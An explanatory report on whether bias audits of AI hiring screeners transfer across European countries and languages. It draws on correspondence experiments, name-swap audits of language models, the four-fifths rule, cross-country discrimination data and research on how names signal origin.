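# Do Bias Audits of Hiring AI Transfer Across European Labour Markets and Languages?

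## What a hiring bias audit measures and what it means for one to transfer

A hiring bias audit tests whether a selection procedure treats equally qualified applicants differently because of their origin, gender or another legally protected trait. For decades, audits tested how employers responded to applications. Increasingly, they test screening models, which are AI models that score, rank, or accept and reject applicants from their CVs. Most published audits of these models use English CVs and American names, while employers run the same models on applications in Dutch, French, German and other languages. Whether a result from one language or country holds in another depends on the models, the labour markets and what the audit measured. Audits sometimes seem to disagree only because they measured different things.

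### How a model screens applicants

Employers can screen applicants with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Their software gives the model a job description and a CV and requests either a score, say from 0 to 100, or a decision to shortlist or reject.

A model's scores can change without changing its shortlisting decisions. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, had four language models judge 210 artificial CVs for 14 jobs in India. When they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, the average score from the model MiniMax-M3 fell from 72.0 to 59.5. When they added three desirable qualifications instead, it rose to 81.2. MiniMax-M3 shortlisted every version every time, probably because even the weakened CV scored above its threshold. The researchers estimated each model's threshold by finding the score cut-off that best reproduced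 its yes-or-no decisions. This was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for two of the other models, although no cut-off reproduced those two models' decisions very well. MiniMax-M3 would therefore probably shortlist a CV it scored at 60, while either of those two models would probably reject a CV it gave the same score.

The third method uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Software then ranks candidates by the cosine similarity between their CV and the job description (the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way). The recruiter may look only at the top ten. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of them at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, describe a version in which a language model first rewrites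 every CV, whatever its language, as a short structured text in English, and the embedding model receives only that text. Other systems compare candidates in the original language, and *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) tests embedding models this way in languages including Dutch and French. The choice matters because converting a French CV to English may remove its gendered word forms before the ranking starts.

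### The correspondence study

Audits of AI are modelled on the correspondence study, a field experiment in which researchers send employers matched fictitious applications that differ only in a signal such as the name, and compare the replies. Economists had earlier looked for discrimination in wage statistics, attributing to discrimination any pay difference that education and experience could not explain. But surveys do not record everything an employer sees, so the unexplained difference could have had another cause. Sending trained actors to interviews isolated discrimination better, but no two actors match in everything, and actors who know the purpose of a study can unintentionally produce the result they expect.

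The modern standard goes back to *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004). Between July 2001 and May 2002, the researchers sent close to 5,000 CVs in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs. They typically sent two stronger and two weaker CVs to each advertisement, and within each pair they randomly gave one CV a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They drew the names from Massachusetts birth certificates of the 1970s, then asked thirty people in public places in Chicago what each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black names by frequency, because many respondents did not perceive them that way.

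CVs with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for CVs with Black-sounding names. The names were assigned at random, so only the name can explain the difference. A better CV also raised the callback rate more for White applicants (from 8.50% to 10.79%) than for Black applicants (from 6.19% to 6.70%).

Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that their method measures callbacks, not job offers or wages. Some employers may overlook an applicant's name or not infer the intended race from it. Experiments that use newspaper advertisements also miss people who find work through acquaintances. Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert (2021), in *The State of Hiring Discrimination*, pooled 306 such experiments with over 900,000 applications and still called this the reference method for measuring hiring discrimination. They had to track how each study defined a callback,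 because some count only invitations to interview while others count any positive reply, such as a request for more information.

### The name-swap audit

A name-swap audit is a correspondence study run on an AI system, in which the model receives the same CV under different names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) took about 6,000 real American job postings and built four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers prompted each of fourteen language models to act as a hiring manager and answer, in one word, whether to invite the candidate to a phone screen.

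An audit of a hiring model can match applications more closely than the correspondence experiment it copies. Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send each employer different CVs, because an employer would notice receiving the same one twice, and they relied on randomisation to even out the differences. A model can assess each application in a separate request, without access to the previous one, so the two profiles can be identical except for the name. However, the audit leaves out the employer. The model responds to a prompt the researchers wrote, and no recruiter with a vacancy to fill acts on its answer or overrules it.

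In 953 of the 24,024 pairs tested on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, only the White name got a yes, and in 443 only the Black name did. The remaining 22,628 pairs got the same answer for both names, so they add nothing to the difference. The yes rate was therefore higher for White names by (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

### Gaps, ratios and the four-fifths rule

The callback gap is the difference, in percentage points, between two groups' rates of positive replies. The callback ratio is one rate divided by the other. Bertrand and Mullainathan's rates give a gap of 3.20 points, and dividing the White rate by the Black rate gives a ratio of 1.50. Lippens and colleagues divide the minority rate by the majority rate, which gives 0.67 for the same data, or a third fewer callbacks for Black applicants.

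The second form is more convenient because it fits the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US federal guidelines of 1978. Under the text that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission applies (EEOC, 2024), a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Under the same text, a smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. Raghavan and Kim (2026) note that computer scientists often refer to the four-fifths ratio as a measure of a tool's legal compliance.

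That assumption is now doubtful even in the United States. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines are unlawful, and the federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to them from its own regulations. The EEOC is moving to rescind them, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026, but no final rule was out when it wrote. Auditors still use the 80% line, as Yashwant and colleagues did in August 2026.

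Gap and ratio need not agree, as some invented rates show.

| Majority rate | Minority rate | Callback gap | Callback ratio (minority / majority) | Four-fifths test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 5 points | 0.75 | fails |
| 60% | 55% | 5 points | 0.92 | passes |
| 60% | 45% | 15 points | 0.75 | fails |

In each of the first two rows, the minority's selection rate is five percentage points below the majority's. The rows differ only in how many applicants the screen lets through, and a more lenient screen passes the audit more easily. Comparing rejection rates instead makes the more lenient screen look worse, because the minority's rejection rate is about 6% above the majority's in the first row (85% against 80%) and 12.5% above it in the second (45% against 40%).

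This matters in practice because language models can select a far larger share of applicants than employers do. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found that five recent models shortlisted 56% of the applicants in its hiring test. If the rate for White applicants in Boston and Chicago had been 56%, the same gap of 3.20 points would have given a ratio of 0.94, which passes comfortably.

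When a model scores CVs, audits usually measure the score gap, which is the difference between two groups' average scores on the same CVs. Roy and colleagues found no statistically significant link between scores and surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes. But on one weakened IT CV, the model GPT-OSS-120B gave 55 to "Pooja Nadar", who has a protected-group surname, and 78 to "Pooja Duraisamy". On a legal CV, another model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, gave the higher score to the applicant with the protected-group surname, with 78 for "Sneha Yadav" and 55 for "Sneha Jha". Differences in opposite directions like these cancel out in the average, but they still affect individual applicants.

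Rankings need their own measures, mainly how many places candidates move and what share of them move on or off the shortlist (the flip rate). In a demonstration, Yashwant and colleagues ranked 100 artificial candidates for each of five jobs. One treatment changed the default profile, a young French man, to an older French woman with a disability. The average similarity to the job changed by only 0.0074, well within the tolerance of 0.02, but candidates moved 5.33 places on average, and 3.2% moved into or out of the top ten.

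That design affects what a "pass" means, because candidates with the same treatment competed only with one another. If the model had marked down every older woman by the same amount, their order would not have changed and only the average score would have shown it. Every treatment shortlists ten out of 100 candidates, so a real ratio of selection rates would always be 1. The audit instead compares the 80% threshold with the share of the original top ten that stays in the top ten, which was between 0.84 and 0.92. That share is a sensible measure of stability, but it is not the ratio in the American guidelines, although it has the same name and threshold. Passing one test therefore does not show that a model would pass the other.

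### Four senses of transfer

Transfer is the degree to which an audit result in one setting predicts the result in another. The prediction can concern four different things.

A claim that an audit result transfers may concern only direction, meaning that if the majority's names do better in one setting, they do better in the other. It may concern the order of groups, which requires at least three groups to test, the same ones in both settings. It may concern size, in which case the claim must specify whether the gap or the ratio stays the same, since the table shows that they can't both stay the same when the overall acceptance rate changes. Or it may concern the verdict, pass or fail, which a buyer of screening software is likely to look at first.

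An audit result can transfer in one sense but not in the others. The first two rows of the table have the same direction and the same gap but opposite verdicts. The verdict can also stay the same when the direction of the bias flips. A model that accepts 50% of men and 48% of women in one language, and 48% of men and 50% of women in another, passes both times with a ratio of 0.96.

Audits that find no difference are harder to compare, because that result depends on how small a difference each audit could have detected. Vohra and Ravikiran tested the same five models on hiring, lending and medical triage, and found no demographic difference that survived statistical correction in any of the three. The test was prompted by an earlier study of charitable aid, which had reported a ranking penalty of 0.067 positions. The hiring data rule out a penalty larger than 0.052 positions, and so exclude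 an effect of the reported size. The limits for lending and triage were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a penalty of that size could still exist in both.

### What changes between one setting and the next

Moving an audit from Chicago to Rotterdam changes several things at once. The CV, the job description and the prompt can each be in a different language. Names drawn from Massachusetts birth certificates signal race to an American, but there is no reason to expect them to send the same signal in the Netherlands. The minorities also differ. Yashwant and colleagues' French-style test includes North African names and a knowledge of Arabic, neither of which a Black-White comparison from the United States covers. CV conventions vary, for instance on photographs and dates of birth. The mix of jobs varies too, which affects how many applicants get through and therefore the ratio. Employers in different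 European countries also discriminate to different degrees, so the human benchmark changes as well.

Audit results can change within one country when the model or the prompt changes. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names. None of the thirteen later models significantly did so, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. The order of the CVs can also affect the result. Roy and colleagues found that models comparing two CVs picked the stronger one more often when it came second. Vohra and Ravikiran, using other models and lists of four, found an advantage for the candidate listed first, about as large as any demographic effect they measured on that outcome. Rewording the instructions made no detectable difference in their test. They conclude that an audit certifies the interface and wording it tests.

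If an English audit of one model and a Dutch audit of another produce different results, language may not be the cause. To isolate the effect of language, auditors need to use the same model, the same kind of request and equivalent CVs in both languages.

Suppose a Dutch or German employer has a favourable audit of a screening model, run on English CVs with American names. Whatever testing European law may require, which parts of that result (the direction and size of any differences between groups, the order of the groups, the verdict) will hold when the same model screens local applicants in their own language?

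## Field experiments on employers: how discrimination differs between European countries

European employers do not all penalise the same groups by roughly the same amount, so an auditor who tests a few groups in one country cannot assume that the same ones are at risk in the next. Researchers took a long time to establish this because most correspondence studies cover a single country and differ in design as well as place.

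### One experiment in six countries

The EU-funded project GEMM (Growth, Equal opportunities, Migration and Markets) ran a harmonised experiment, meaning one design used in several countries, which *Ethnic discrimination in hiring* (Lancee, 2021) describes. Between July 2016 and June 2018, research teams sent employers 19,181 applications in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, the UK (in practice England) and the United States. The fictitious applicants were 22 to 26 years old and had four years of work experience. They applied for jobs as cooks, payroll clerks, receptionists, sales representatives, software developers and store assistants. Where a country had too few vacancies, the teams added trades such as hairdressing and plumbing.

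The experiment covered 53 minority groups, defined by the country the applicant's family came from. Every country used the same 31 groups, and each team added five of local interest. A quarter of the applications came from majority applicants, another quarter from two large local minorities, and half from the remaining minority groups. GEMM therefore has enough applications to estimate discrimination against Moroccans in the Netherlands separately, but hardly enough to do the same for Albanians there.

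A name is an implicit signal, which only suggests where someone's family is from. GEMM added explicit signals of origin. The CV listed a second mother tongue, and the cover letter named the country the family had come from, such as Turkey. Minority applicants were either born in the country where they were applying or had arrived at age six, and the cover letter explained that they had done all their relevant education and training there, so employers had little reason to worry about a foreign diploma or weak language skills.

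Each employer received only one application. Many older experiments sent a matched pair of applications to the same vacancy, but Lancee cites a German comparison by Weichselbaumer, who found that this can bias the result. Personnel managers who notice the similarity may guess that they are being tested and treat the minority applicant well, which makes discrimination look smaller than it is.

The teams adapted their applications to each country's conventions as well as its language. German applications were more formal and included copies of school certificates, which would have looked odd in the Netherlands. German, Dutch and Spanish CVs could include a photograph, while British and Norwegian ones did not. Employers' replies also differed. British employers mostly rejected applicants by not answering, whereas Dutch employers sent an explicit rejection almost as often as they stayed silent.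 In Spain nearly every positive reply was an invitation, but German and British employers asked for more information about as often as they invited someone. The teams therefore counted any sign of interest as a callback.

### The same minorities in different countries

*Muslim by default or religious discrimination?* (Di Stasio, Lancee and colleagues, 2019) uses the European part of the data to compare majority applicants with applicants from fifteen countries with substantial Muslim populations, including Turkey, Morocco, Pakistan and Nigeria. All the applicants mentioned volunteer work. Some minority applicants had volunteered at a Muslim organisation and the rest at a secular one. The gaps and ratios below compare majority applicants with minority applicants who did not mention Islam.

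| Country | Majority callback rate | Minority, secular organisation | Callback gap | Callback ratio (minority / majority) | Minority, Muslim organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 50.6% | 44.3% | 6.2 points | 0.88 | 40.6% |
| Netherlands | 53.4% | 40.8% | 12.6 points | 0.76 | 35.3% |
| Norway | 32.2% | 16.6% | 15.6 points | 0.52 | 10.9% |
| Spain | 17.2% | 19.2% | −2.0 points | 1.12 | 16.3% |
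| UK | 24.2% | 13.9% | 10.3 points | 0.58 | 12.4% |

Norwegian employers show the most discrimination on both measures, and Spanish employers show no measurable penalty. After adjusting for the mix of jobs in each country, Di Stasio and colleagues found a gap of 13.1 points in Norway, 10.8 in the UK and 9.8 in the Netherlands. The German gap of 5.6 points was no longer statistically significant at the usual level.

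It is harder to say whether British or Dutch employers discriminate more. The raw gap in callback rates is larger in the Netherlands, but the ratio of minority to majority callbacks is much worse in Britain, where employers reply positively to majority applicants less than half as often as Dutch employers do. The comparison also depends on what counts as a callback. When Di Stasio and colleagues counted only explicit expressions of interest, such as invitations to an interview, the British ratio rose to 0.71 and the Dutch one fell to 0.72. The difference in ratios had come largely from requests for more information and other weak signs of interest.

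Adding the word "Muslim" to the name of the volunteer organisation lowered minority applicants' callback rate by about four further percentage points across the five countries. Norway was the only individual country with a clear effect, of six points. The samples in Germany and the Netherlands may have been too small to detect an effect.

Lancee also summarises a GEMM study by Ramos, Thijssen and Coenders, which found that applicants of Moroccan origin were six percentage points less likely than majority applicants to get a positive reply in Spain, and fourteen points less likely in the Netherlands. (The table shows no penalty in Spain because an average over fifteen origins can hide a penalty against one.) Lancee takes the larger gap as a sign of greater discrimination in the Netherlands. But Spanish employers reply positively to few applicants of any kind. A rough calculation, which assumes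 that the majority rates in the table also apply to the Moroccan comparison, gives a callback ratio of about 0.65 in Spain and 0.74 in the Netherlands, which would make Spain look worse.

Larsen and Di Stasio expected British employers to treat Pakistani applicants better than Norwegian employers did. Their reasons were that employers can hire and fire more easily in the UK, so a hiring mistake costs them less, and that British anti-discrimination law is stricter. They found no substantial difference between the two countries.

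The results for Latin Americans are the hardest to generalise across countries. Yemane and Fernández-Reino found strong discrimination in the United States against Latino men but no significant discrimination against Latino women. In Spain, they found a substantial penalty for women and none for men. An audit that used only men's names would therefore detect discrimination in the United States but not in Spain, and one that used only women's names would give the opposite result. The researchers attribute this to different stereotypes of Latino men and women in the two countries.

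### Turkish applicants in Germany and the Netherlands

*Discrimination against Turkish minorities in Germany and the Netherlands* (Thijssen, Lancee and colleagues, 2021) is the comparison closest to a controlled test of the effect of country. Turkish communities in both countries go back largely to the guest-worker programmes of the 1960s and 1970s. The study used 652 German and 935 Dutch applications from GEMM, about 30% of them from applicants of Turkish origin. Overall rates of positive replies were similar in Germany (54%) and the Netherlands (49%), so the gap and the ratio cannot rank the two countries differently here.

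In Germany, 53% of majority applicants and 49% of Turkish-origin applicants got a positive reply, a gap of about five points before rounding. In the Netherlands, the rates were 55% and 40%, a gap of fifteen points. The callback ratios are 0.92 and 0.73. A screening model with these results would pass the four-fifths test in Germany and fail it in the Netherlands.

The German gap is not statistically significant, and given its standard error, it could plausibly be anything from a penalty of twelve points to an advantage of three. The difference between the two countries is 10.6 points and only just significant, with a 95% interval from under one point to about 21. Dutch employers probably did discriminate more against Turkish applicants than German employers did, but the estimate of three times as much is unreliable.

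A popular explanation for why German employers would discriminate less is that they receive more information about each applicant. According to the theory of statistical discrimination, employers who know little about an applicant rely on their beliefs about the applicant's group. Applicants in Germany traditionally send school and training certificates, a photograph and sometimes a reference, so employers would have less need to guess. If this is right, extra information should help Turkish applicants more than majority applicants, and it should help most in the Netherlands, where applications include fewer documents.

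Thijssen and colleagues tested this by randomly adding three kinds of information to the applications: a photograph, a good final grade, and a description of strong performance in the last job. None significantly narrowed the gap. The photograph came closest, with a gap 8.7 points smaller in the pooled data, but this result was only marginally significant and did not hold up in either country alone. None of the three worked noticeably better in the Netherlands.

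This is evidence against the explanation but does not rule it out. The standard errors on the German-Dutch comparisons are ten points or more, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. It also did not vary school certificates within either country, and these may matter most because employers can check them, unlike an applicant's own account of working hard. All the German applications included certificates and none of the Dutch ones did, because breaking local custom would have made the applications look strange. The researchers therefore could not separate the effect of certificates from the effect of the country.

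The researchers also considered prejudice and hiring procedures as explanations. Prejudice alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because surveys do not clearly show more prejudice against Turks in the Netherlands than in Germany. German companies may have more formal hiring procedures, which leave less room for first impressions, but GEMM did not measure this.

### France, Belgium and the problem of comparing separate studies

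GEMM did not include France or Belgium, so the evidence for those countries comes from separate national experiments. *Do Some Countries Discriminate More than Others?* (Quillian, Heath and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 97 field experiments with more than 200,000 applications in nine countries: Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States. It divides the majority's callback rate by the minority's, so a higher number means more discrimination. The table gives the average ratios for applicants of Middle Eastern and North African origin, a category that includes Turks, along with their inverses for comparison with the figures above.

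| Country | Experiments on this group | Majority / minority | Minority / majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 16 | 1.78 | 0.56 |
| Sweden | 7 | 1.65 | 0.61 |
| Belgium | 3 | 1.49 | 0.67 |
| Netherlands | 8 | 1.36 | 0.74 |
| Germany | 5 | 1.24 | 0.81 |

Black applicants in France did worse still. Majority applicants there received about twice as many callbacks (a ratio of 2.02).

These experiments differ in much more than location. French researchers, for example, may have picked tougher occupations or sent stronger signals of origin. Quillian and colleagues tried to account for such differences by adjusting for the applicants' sex and education, the type of job, the year, and whether applications were made in writing or in person. Ratios were about 12% higher in tests done in person than in written ones, and about 16% lower where applicants typically had a degree than where they had finished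 only high school or less.

After the adjustments, France's ratio was 43% above the American one, compared with 34% in a simpler model that accounted only for country and minority group. Sweden's was the next highest at 30% above, a difference that was only marginally significant. The ratios for Belgium (4% above), the Netherlands (3% above) and Germany (8% below) were not statistically different from the American one.

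These adjustments can only account for design features that researchers recorded. Based on the meta-analysis's estimate of the remaining variation between experiments in the same country, a typical result is still about 23% above or below what would be expected from its country and design. The adjusted figures for Belgium and Germany are only 13% apart. The evidence that French employers discriminate more is solid, because it rests on 21 experiments and a large difference, but there is not enough evidence to rank Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany.

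Differences in design can also hide a real difference between countries. The Netherlands and Germany look alike in the meta-analysis, but the harmonised experiment found a clear difference between them for Turkish applicants. Timing may explain some of this, because the average experiment in the meta-analysis dates from around 2000. *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups*, a review for policymakers from the labour-economics institute IZA, reports that discrimination against Black, Middle Eastern and North African applicants has risen in the Netherlands since 1985 and has fallen in France since 2005, from a very high level.

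The choice of minority groups can make discrimination appear to change over time. IZA notes that ethnic discrimination in European experiments seemed to decline between 2005 and 2020. The decline disappears after accounting for which groups researchers studied. In the later years, researchers sent more applications from Europeans and Turks and fewer from applicants of Middle Eastern and North African origin, who face larger penalties.

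French experiments show how much the strength of a religious signal can matter. Di Stasio and colleagues describe three. Valfort (2017) sent applications from Lebanese immigrants who differed only in religion: Muslim, Jewish or Catholic. Muslim men had to send four times as many applications as Catholic men to get an interview. When applicants of Muslim background signalled that they were non-religious by volunteering with a secular scouting association, the difference from comparable Christians was modest and not statistically significant. Adida, Laitin and Valfort (2010) found that Muslim women of Senegalese origin were 2.5 times less likely to get a callback than Catholic women of the same origin. Pierné (2013) varied origin and religion separately for men applying for estate-agency jobs and found a penalty for each.

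These effects are far larger than any in GEMM, where mentioning a Muslim organisation reduced callbacks by a third in Norway and by 8% to 15% in the other four countries. French employers may well penalise visible religion more, but the studies also differ in design. GEMM had no French arm, and its signal was one added word, which its researchers call mild. The French studies compared Muslims with Catholics, while GEMM compared them with people who mentioned no religion. How much of the difference is due to France remains unknown.

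Belgium has the least evidence in the meta-analysis, with three experiments and 5,989 applications. The table shows that Moroccan and Turkish applicants did clearly worse than the majority. The single estimate for Black applicants, from an experiment with Congolese names, is a ratio of 1.05, which would mean almost no discrimination. But IZA, drawing on later reviews, lists Belgium with France and Great Britain as countries where Black applicants face more discrimination than in the United States, so one experiment was evidently not enough evidence.

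Official statistics are a poor substitute for field experiments. Quillian and colleagues compared their estimates of discrimination in each country with the ratio of immigrant to native unemployment and found a correlation of only about 0.2. Unemployment gaps also depend on education and on who migrates where, so an auditor cannot use them to tell where employers discriminate most.

The ranking of minority groups may carry over between countries better than the size of the penalty they face. Quillian and colleagues tested whether each country has its own pattern of favoured and disfavoured minorities. The data better fit a simpler model, in which the penalties for all groups differ between countries by the same proportion. In most places Black, Asian, and Middle Eastern or North African applicants faced similar penalties, and white immigrants faced a smaller one. However, the analysis used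 five very broad groups, and all the German experiments tested Turks while all the Norwegian ones tested Pakistanis, so the experiments in either country couldn't show a ranking. The analysis also didn't separate men from women within each group, which is where GEMM found the reversal for Latin Americans.

### Men and women

The direction of gender discrimination is much more consistent. *Gender Discrimination in Hiring* (Birkelund, Lancee and colleagues, 2021) compared callbacks for men and women in all six GEMM countries. The researchers found no discrimination against women in any country, but they found discrimination against men in Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the UK. They found none against men in Norway or the United States. Employers preferred women for jobs that women mostly do, and the researchers did not find employers treating men as the better fit anywhere.

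Among the majority and Turkish-origin applicants in Thijssen and colleagues' German data, women were twelve percentage points more likely than men to get a positive reply, about twice the penalty for Turkish origin. In the Dutch data, the difference between women and men was five points and only marginally significant, while the Turkish penalty was fifteen points. An auditor who applied Dutch priorities in Germany would therefore focus on Turkish origin, even though the gender gap there was larger.

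GEMM tested only young applicants in a few occupations, so its results may not apply to every job. IZA's review covers more occupations and finds that employers have typically favoured men in male-dominated work such as carpentry and truck driving. That penalty for women has shrunk and has not been significant since 2009. In an audit, the choice of jobs may affect the result for gender more than the choice of country.

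### Worldwide averages and the newest experiments

According to IZA's figures for the meta-analysis by Lippens and colleagues, applicants from ethnic minorities receive 29% fewer positive replies than majority applicants, averaged across countries. The gap is 41% for applicants of Middle Eastern and North African origin and 19% for Northern and Western Europeans. IZA calls it "almost non-existent" for Hispanic applicants.

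These averages are poor predictors of discrimination in a particular country. According to Quillian and colleagues, applicants of Middle Eastern and North African origin get 44% fewer callbacks than the majority in France and 19% fewer in Germany. The worldwide figure of 41% is close to the French one but more than double the German one. The Hispanic average comes mainly from American experiments, so it is weak evidence that discrimination against Latin American women in Spain is low.

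For most grounds of discrimination with a sizeable number of experiments, Lippens and colleagues attribute over 80% of the variation in results to real differences between experiments, not to chance. Their prediction intervals, which estimate where the result of a new experiment is likely to fall, are mostly very wide. Their collection also includes only studies written in English, which is a limitation when the question is about other languages.

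Some of the largest penalties are for disability and age rather than origin. IZA reports that applicants with a disability get 41% fewer positive replies, and older applicants about 34% fewer. American results would lead a European employer to underestimate the age penalty. Older applicants receive about half as many positive replies as younger ones in European experiments and about two-thirds as many in American ones, even though the American studies used older applicants and wider age differences.

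*Different Market, Same Treatment?* (Devos, Lippens and colleagues, 2026) compared hiring with rental housing, using correspondence experiments from 2000 to 2024. The racial and ethnic gap was about 15% larger in hiring, but discrimination against people of lower social origin was stronger in housing. So even within one country, a result from one market is an unreliable guide to another. Quillian and colleagues had already noted that Germany's low discrimination in hiring does not extend to housing.

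*Organizational Context of Ethnic Discrimination* (Buttler, Bjørnshagen and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to eastern Europe with a harmonised survey of recruiters in Germany, Norway, Poland and Romania. Recruiters rated how likely their organisation would be to hire invented applicants whose nationality varied at random. They also reported on formal hiring procedures that GEMM could not observe, including whether their organisation uses written criteria and whether a panel makes the decision. However, recruiters who know they are answering a survey may give more socially acceptable ratings than they would give real applicants.

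EqualStrength, another EU project, again used real vacancies. According to DeZIM Institut, a German research institute involved in the project, it uses harmonised correspondence tests on jobs, housing and childcare in nine European countries. The project's first report, CORDIS's *From one closed door to another*, names Muslim, Roma and Black minorities as its focus. Including the Roma is important because GEMM defined its groups by country of origin, so it could not cover a minority that has lived in Europe for centuries.

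### Why a model need not behave like local employers

These experiments studied people reading applications, but auditors can use the findings to choose which groups to test. A Dutch audit needs Turkish and Moroccan applicants, a French one needs Black and North African applicants and some signal of religion, and a Spanish one needs Latin American women as well as men.

Dutch employers discriminate more than German employers, by about ten points, but a screening model will not necessarily do the same, because a vendor can sell the same model in both countries. The model would reproduce the difference only if it had learned something specific to each country, from Dutch and German text or from local hiring records. That is possible, and more likely if a company trains the model on its own past decisions, so each case needs testing.

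Employers in Boston and Chicago favoured White names, while most of the recent language models that Gao and colleagues audited favoured Black ones. If the direction of bias can differ between employers and models within one country, we cannot use a European field experiment to predict the result of a European model audit.

The sizes of the gaps are not directly comparable either. GEMM signalled an applicant's origin through the name, the languages on the CV and a sentence in the cover letter, while most name-swap audits change only the name. If a model shows a gap of two points for Turkish names where Dutch employers showed fifteen, the model may be fairer than the employers, or it may have received a weaker signal of origin.

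## Names, photographs and other signals of origin on a CV

A name-swap audit measures discrimination by origin only if the reader, whether a recruiter or a model, infers the intended origin from the name. A list of names that works in one country may fail in another because readers there do not recognise the origin. The names may also suggest a social class, a religion, or how long the family has lived in the country, and the audit then measures the response to these and to origin together.

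### Which origins readers recognise

*Signaling ethnic-national origin through names?* (Martiniello and Verhaeghe, 2022) tested this in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The 990 respondents, all Belgians with Belgian-born parents, each rated ten names from a list of 180. The names were Belgian, Moroccan, Turkish, Polish or Congolese, and people of each minority background had checked the minority names. Some names combined a Belgian first name with a foreign surname, as in the last row of the table.

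| Names | Country recognised | Gender recognised | Seen as religious | Seen as lower class | Seen as highly educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian | 79.5% | 93.8% | 11.5% | 3.4% | 39.1% |
| Polish | 35.0% | 90.4% | 31.1% | 11.9% | 25.1% |
| Turkish | 34.5% | 62.5% | 40.6% | 19.2% | 19.0% |
| Moroccan | 34.0% | 80.1% | 45.8% | 22.9% | 17.7% |
| Congolese | 11.4% | 70.9% | 35.2% | 17.8% | 22.2% |
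| Belgian first name, Moroccan surname | 21.3% | 91.2% | 31.3% | 12.5% | 25.3% |

Respondents named the right country for only about a third of the Turkish, Moroccan and Polish names, and for far fewer of the Congolese ones. Hardly anyone took the names for Belgian. The researchers reported a success rate of about 99% at telling foreign names from Belgian ones, but they counted every answer except "Belgian" as correct, including "don't know", so the figure does not show how many respondents recognised the names as foreign.

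Poor recognition of names is a problem for any audit that ranks minorities by name alone. If Belgian employers call back fewer applicants with Moroccan names than with Turkish ones, the reason may not be their view of Moroccans, because many may not know which names are Moroccan. Martiniello and Verhaeghe acknowledge that recruiters see more names than the general public and may recognise them better, but their survey did not test recruiters.

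American readers identify names more accurately. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) asked 7,881 people in the United States which race or ethnicity they associated with first names from New York birth records. When the surname matched, they identified White names correctly 92.4% of the time and Black names 82.5% of the time. The task is easier in American studies because readers usually have to recognise only a broad group such as Black or Hispanic, rather than a country as in European studies. Martiniello and Verhaeghe attribute the difference in accuracy partly to this easier task and partly to Europe's more recent history of immigration.

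Recognition of the Black first names fell to 75.0% when Gaddis gave no surname and to 66.5% when he added a typically White one. He suggests this could explain why three American correspondence studies, run at about the same time and in many of the same cities, disagreed about racial discrimination. The study that found no discrimination signalled Black applicants by putting a "Black" surname after a generic or White first name. Its result may mean that employers did not discriminate or that they did not notice the signal.

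Recognition of a name's intended race also depends on the reader's own race. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 44,000 ratings of 600 full names by 4,026 people in the United States. Respondents identified the intended race for 85% of names from their own group and 71% of names from other groups. Even the best-recognised Black name, Lakisha Jackson, was identified correctly only 89% of the time.

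These surveys tested human readers, so they don't show whether a language model links each name to the intended origin. An auditor can check this before the audit by prompting the model to identify the origin of each name. A model that identifies origins correctly may still not use them when it scores a CV, but if it cannot identify them, a finding of no bias is weak evidence that the model is unbiased.

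### Class, religion and generation

Names that are recognisably Black tend to signal class as well as race. In the New York records, about 92% of the children named DaQuan and of those named Jabari had Black mothers, but only 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari. Across the Black names in Gaddis's survey, respondents recognised 91.8% of those most typical of less-educated mothers and only 59.5% of those most typical of better-educated mothers. An auditor who keeps only the most recognisable Black names will therefore select mostly working-class ones, and may attribute a penalty for class to race.

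Crabtree and colleagues found the same association when they asked about class directly. Respondents expected people with Black or Hispanic names to have less education and lower incomes than people with White names. They were also about 20 percentage points less likely to think someone with a Hispanic name was a US citizen. They were more likely to think someone with an Asian surname was a citizen if the first name was English rather than Asian, so a first name can change how settled a family appears.

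The Belgian results show a similar pattern, which also extends to religion. Respondents were four times as likely to think a person was religious if the name was Moroccan rather than Belgian, and less than half as likely to think the person was highly educated. Putting a Belgian first name before a Moroccan surname reduced both differences but also made the Moroccan origin harder to recognise, so changing the first name does not separate origin from religion and class. About 40% of the answers on religion, class and education were "don't know", and the researchers note that the questions themselves may have prompted stereotypes.

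Whether the level of education a name suggests undermines an audit depends on what the auditor wants to measure. If employers assume that applicants are poorly educated because they are Moroccan, that assumption is part of ethnic discrimination and belongs in the result. Martiniello and Verhaeghe see some support for this view in the differences between the groups' averages. But they also found large differences within each group, which suggest that individual names signal more than ethnicity. The share of respondents who saw a name as highly educated ranged from 20% to 51% for Belgian names and from 8% to 31% for Moroccan ones. An auditor who used only one name from each group could therefore pick a Moroccan name that people see as more educated than the Belgian one.

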